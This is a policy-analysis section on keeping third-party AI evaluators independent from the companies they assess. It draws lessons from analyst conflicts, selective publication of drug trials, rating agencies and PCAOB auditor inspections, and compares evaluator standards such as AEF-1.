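In 2003, ten Wall Street investment banks agreed to separate the analysts who recommend shares from the bankers who sell services to the same companies, and to stop bankers influencing analysts' pay. Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach (2009) found that after this settlement and related rules, analysts were no more likely to recommend a company's shares if their own bank did business with it, but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations on such companies. The separation seems to have removed only part of the bias towards clients.

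An AI evaluator could give its misuse team evidence about customers and tell its evaluation team only how a safeguard had failed. The misuse team would receive nothing from staff interviews except information about emergencies and serious crimes, and everyone would know about these exceptions beforehand. The separation would be weaker if the teams shared a director or budget, or if the evaluation team were so small that everyone mixed socially. An evaluator as small as METR would do better to leave misuse cases to another organisation.

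Outsiders can't see whether an information barrier is working, and the UN's experience in Iraq shows how much damage one secret breach can do. A barrier therefore helps public trust only if someone outside the organization checks who has opened which files.

### Control over the report

An evaluator can reach an honest conclusion that the public never sees. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) documented this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* by comparing journal articles with the records of 74 trials that drug companies had registered with American regulators. The regulators considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in journals seemed positive, while regulators considered only 51%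 of all the trials positive.

Editorial control helps keep an evaluator impartial if the evaluator decides what to conclude and when to publish, and the company can remove only specified kinds of secret. Marking each redaction lets readers see where evidence is missing. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's promise that its two reports will also list questions it couldn't assess, which should show readers where Apollo lacked access.

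The evaluator still needs a way to challenge redactions before someone who works for neither side. Disclosure also won't reveal an evaluation that the company cancelled. Medical researchers address this problem by registering trials before they start. AI evaluators could similarly publish a one-line notice when they begin testing a model and explain later if no report appears. But stronger publication rights may lead companies to show evaluators less, so these rights work best alongside a legal right to see records.

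### Several evaluators on one question

A second evaluator makes it harder for one organisation's bias, or one friendship, to decide a finding, and it also catches honest mistakes. In the earlier invented example, when an evaluator finds half of the serious problems and reports them all, there is an 18% chance that a serious problem remains despite a clean report. A second evaluator with the same skill, working separately, would find half of what the first one missed, cutting the chance to about 10%. But if both relied on company records with the same logs missing, the chance would stay at 18%.

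Adding evaluators can backfire if the company being evaluated chooses among them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. When an AI company has two evaluators, the remedy is to have both publish, so that the company can't drop the one it likes less.

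OpenAI's four assessors don't provide this check yet, because each has a different focus. They should find more kinds of problems than one assessor would, but if Apollo misses a sign of sabotage, none of the others is assigned to look for it. OpenAI also gave them very different amounts of time and access, as Mother Jones objected, so a disagreement between two of them could just be due to differences in what they saw.

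### Protection from retaliation

A company can punish an evaluator by suing it or closing its accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, citing users' privacy. In 2023 Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had criticised it. A federal judge threw out the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had had to defend itself for eight months.

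In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish good-faith safety research, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They said broad bans on misuse were deterring researchers from testing models for flaws. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop that October where participants also widely agreed on the need for legal protection.

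Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the rules of engagement, which the company would write. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so a careless auditor could still be liable. UK AISI's accident in July, when its test attacked a real software project, shows why that limit matters.

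A safe harbour from lawsuits matters most to outsiders who test a public product without asking. An invited evaluator is probably more afraid of not being invited back, which a safe harbour can't prevent. Such an evaluator needs a third body to assign it, or funding that continues after an unflattering report. Protecting the evaluator also doesn't protect the people who talk to it, and after the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer has more reason to worry about retaliation than METR does.

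### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditors in the US also have an inspector. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to examine samples of auditors' work and punish bad audits. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

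Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors become stricter when someone may inspect their work.

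Inspections also seem to make audited accounts more believable. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used the staggered start of inspections to study how share prices moved when companies announced unexpected profits or losses. Prices reacted more strongly once the auditor was subject to inspections, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. Investors are experts with money at stake, so this is better evidence about how insurers would treat AI audits than about how the general public would.

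One drawback of inspection is that it can drive firms out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left after the 2002 reforms. These tended to be the worse firms, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. AI evaluation could benefit from similar exits once it has enough evaluators, but losing even five now would be serious.

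A cooling-off period is as necessary for inspectors as for auditors, because inspectors can also be corrupted. From 2015, the audit firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some came from people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB, and one source still worked there while looking for a job at KPMG. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

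An inspector could compare an AI evaluator's private drafts with its published reports, for example to check whether METR had dropped poorly supported praise of companies as readily as poorly supported criticism.

### What the published standards require

Most of the people writing standards for independence are evaluators. The AEF-1 standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR. Adan and colleagues summarize the standard as requiring that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time for the job, and that they control the scope, methods and presentation of results. At a minimum, evaluators must be able to ask the model open-ended questions.

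Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is weaker on personal ties. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling it. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules on access and methods address real weaknesses, so Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the result a coat of paint over captured evaluations. But the gaps are in the same areas where research on analysts and auditors finds bias.

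The September letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for more safeguards than AEF-1. Besides setting limits on ownership and payment, it says companies should embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Companies could redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' information, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would be able to speak privately with employees, contact the board directly and have the same access as senior staff who do similar work. They would also be protected against retaliatory lawsuits.

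Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and four "assurance levels" that tell readers how far to trust an audit. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The levels would help readers notice a company's silence, because a clean report at the lowest level would carry a warning about what the auditor had taken on trust.

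ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products and equipment, classifies these organisations by their ties to what they inspect. Under its 2012 edition, a Type A body can't design, make, supply or maintain the kind of thing it inspects, or belong to a company that does. A Type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A Type C body can belong to a manufacturer or supplier and still inspect for others, as long as nobody inspects an item they produced.

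By analogy, an AI company's own safety testers are Type B, and METR could plausibly qualify as Type A. Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, looks like Type C. These labels would be a quick and useful guide for customers. But a Type A body can still be paid by the company it inspects, so customers couldn't tell from the label whether it faces the pressure that the Gujarat experiment removed.

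### What METR, Transluce and Apollo have adopted

All three evaluators would pass the letter's test on payment, and METR goes furthest by refusing all money from AI companies. But each has relied on an AI company for computing power or working space, which Adan and colleagues would count as a limit on independence.

The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR's Frontier Risk Report, a Transluce study of mental health and SecureBio's principles as early uses of the AEF-1 standard. Adopting it doesn't give an evaluator the power to enforce it, as SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra showed.

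Evaluators have also worked under weaker conditions than the letter calls for. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that fall well short of the letter's on both access and publication. Apollo's list of approved contacts also falls short of the letter's call for candid conversations with relevant staff. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to the letter's conditions.

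Transluce is hard to blame, since it faced much the same choice as SecureBio. But the letter's conditions can't work as a minimum if evaluators must give them up to get access. Evaluators could agree to refuse together, although a company could then hire someone outside the group. A law that set the minimum would remove that option, and evaluators wouldn't each have to bargain for it alone.

### Matching safeguards to losses

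Most of these safeguards change the evaluator's incentives but not the company's, so they do more to reduce bias and public doubt than to prevent the company from staying silent.

| Safeguard | Loss it mainly prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checks and accuracy pay | Bias | Many AI judgements have no definite right answer |
| Pooled funds and assigned evaluators | Bias | Companies or politicians may control the fund |
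| Bans on shares and consulting | Bias and public doubt | Relatives and donors can still have a stake |
| Rotation | Bias from familiarity | New evaluators know less about the company |
| Cooling-off periods | Bias from hopes of a job | Long waits discourage skilled recruits |
| Walls between evaluation and enforcement | Company silence | Staff share managers, budgets or gossip |
| Editorial control with disclosed redactions | Public doubt | The company defines too much as secret, or shows less |
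| Several evaluators on one question | Bias | All of them may rely on the same incomplete records |
| Protection from retaliation | Bias from fear | The company can still decline to invite an evaluator back |
| Inspection of evaluators | Bias and public doubt | Inspectors may want jobs with the evaluators |
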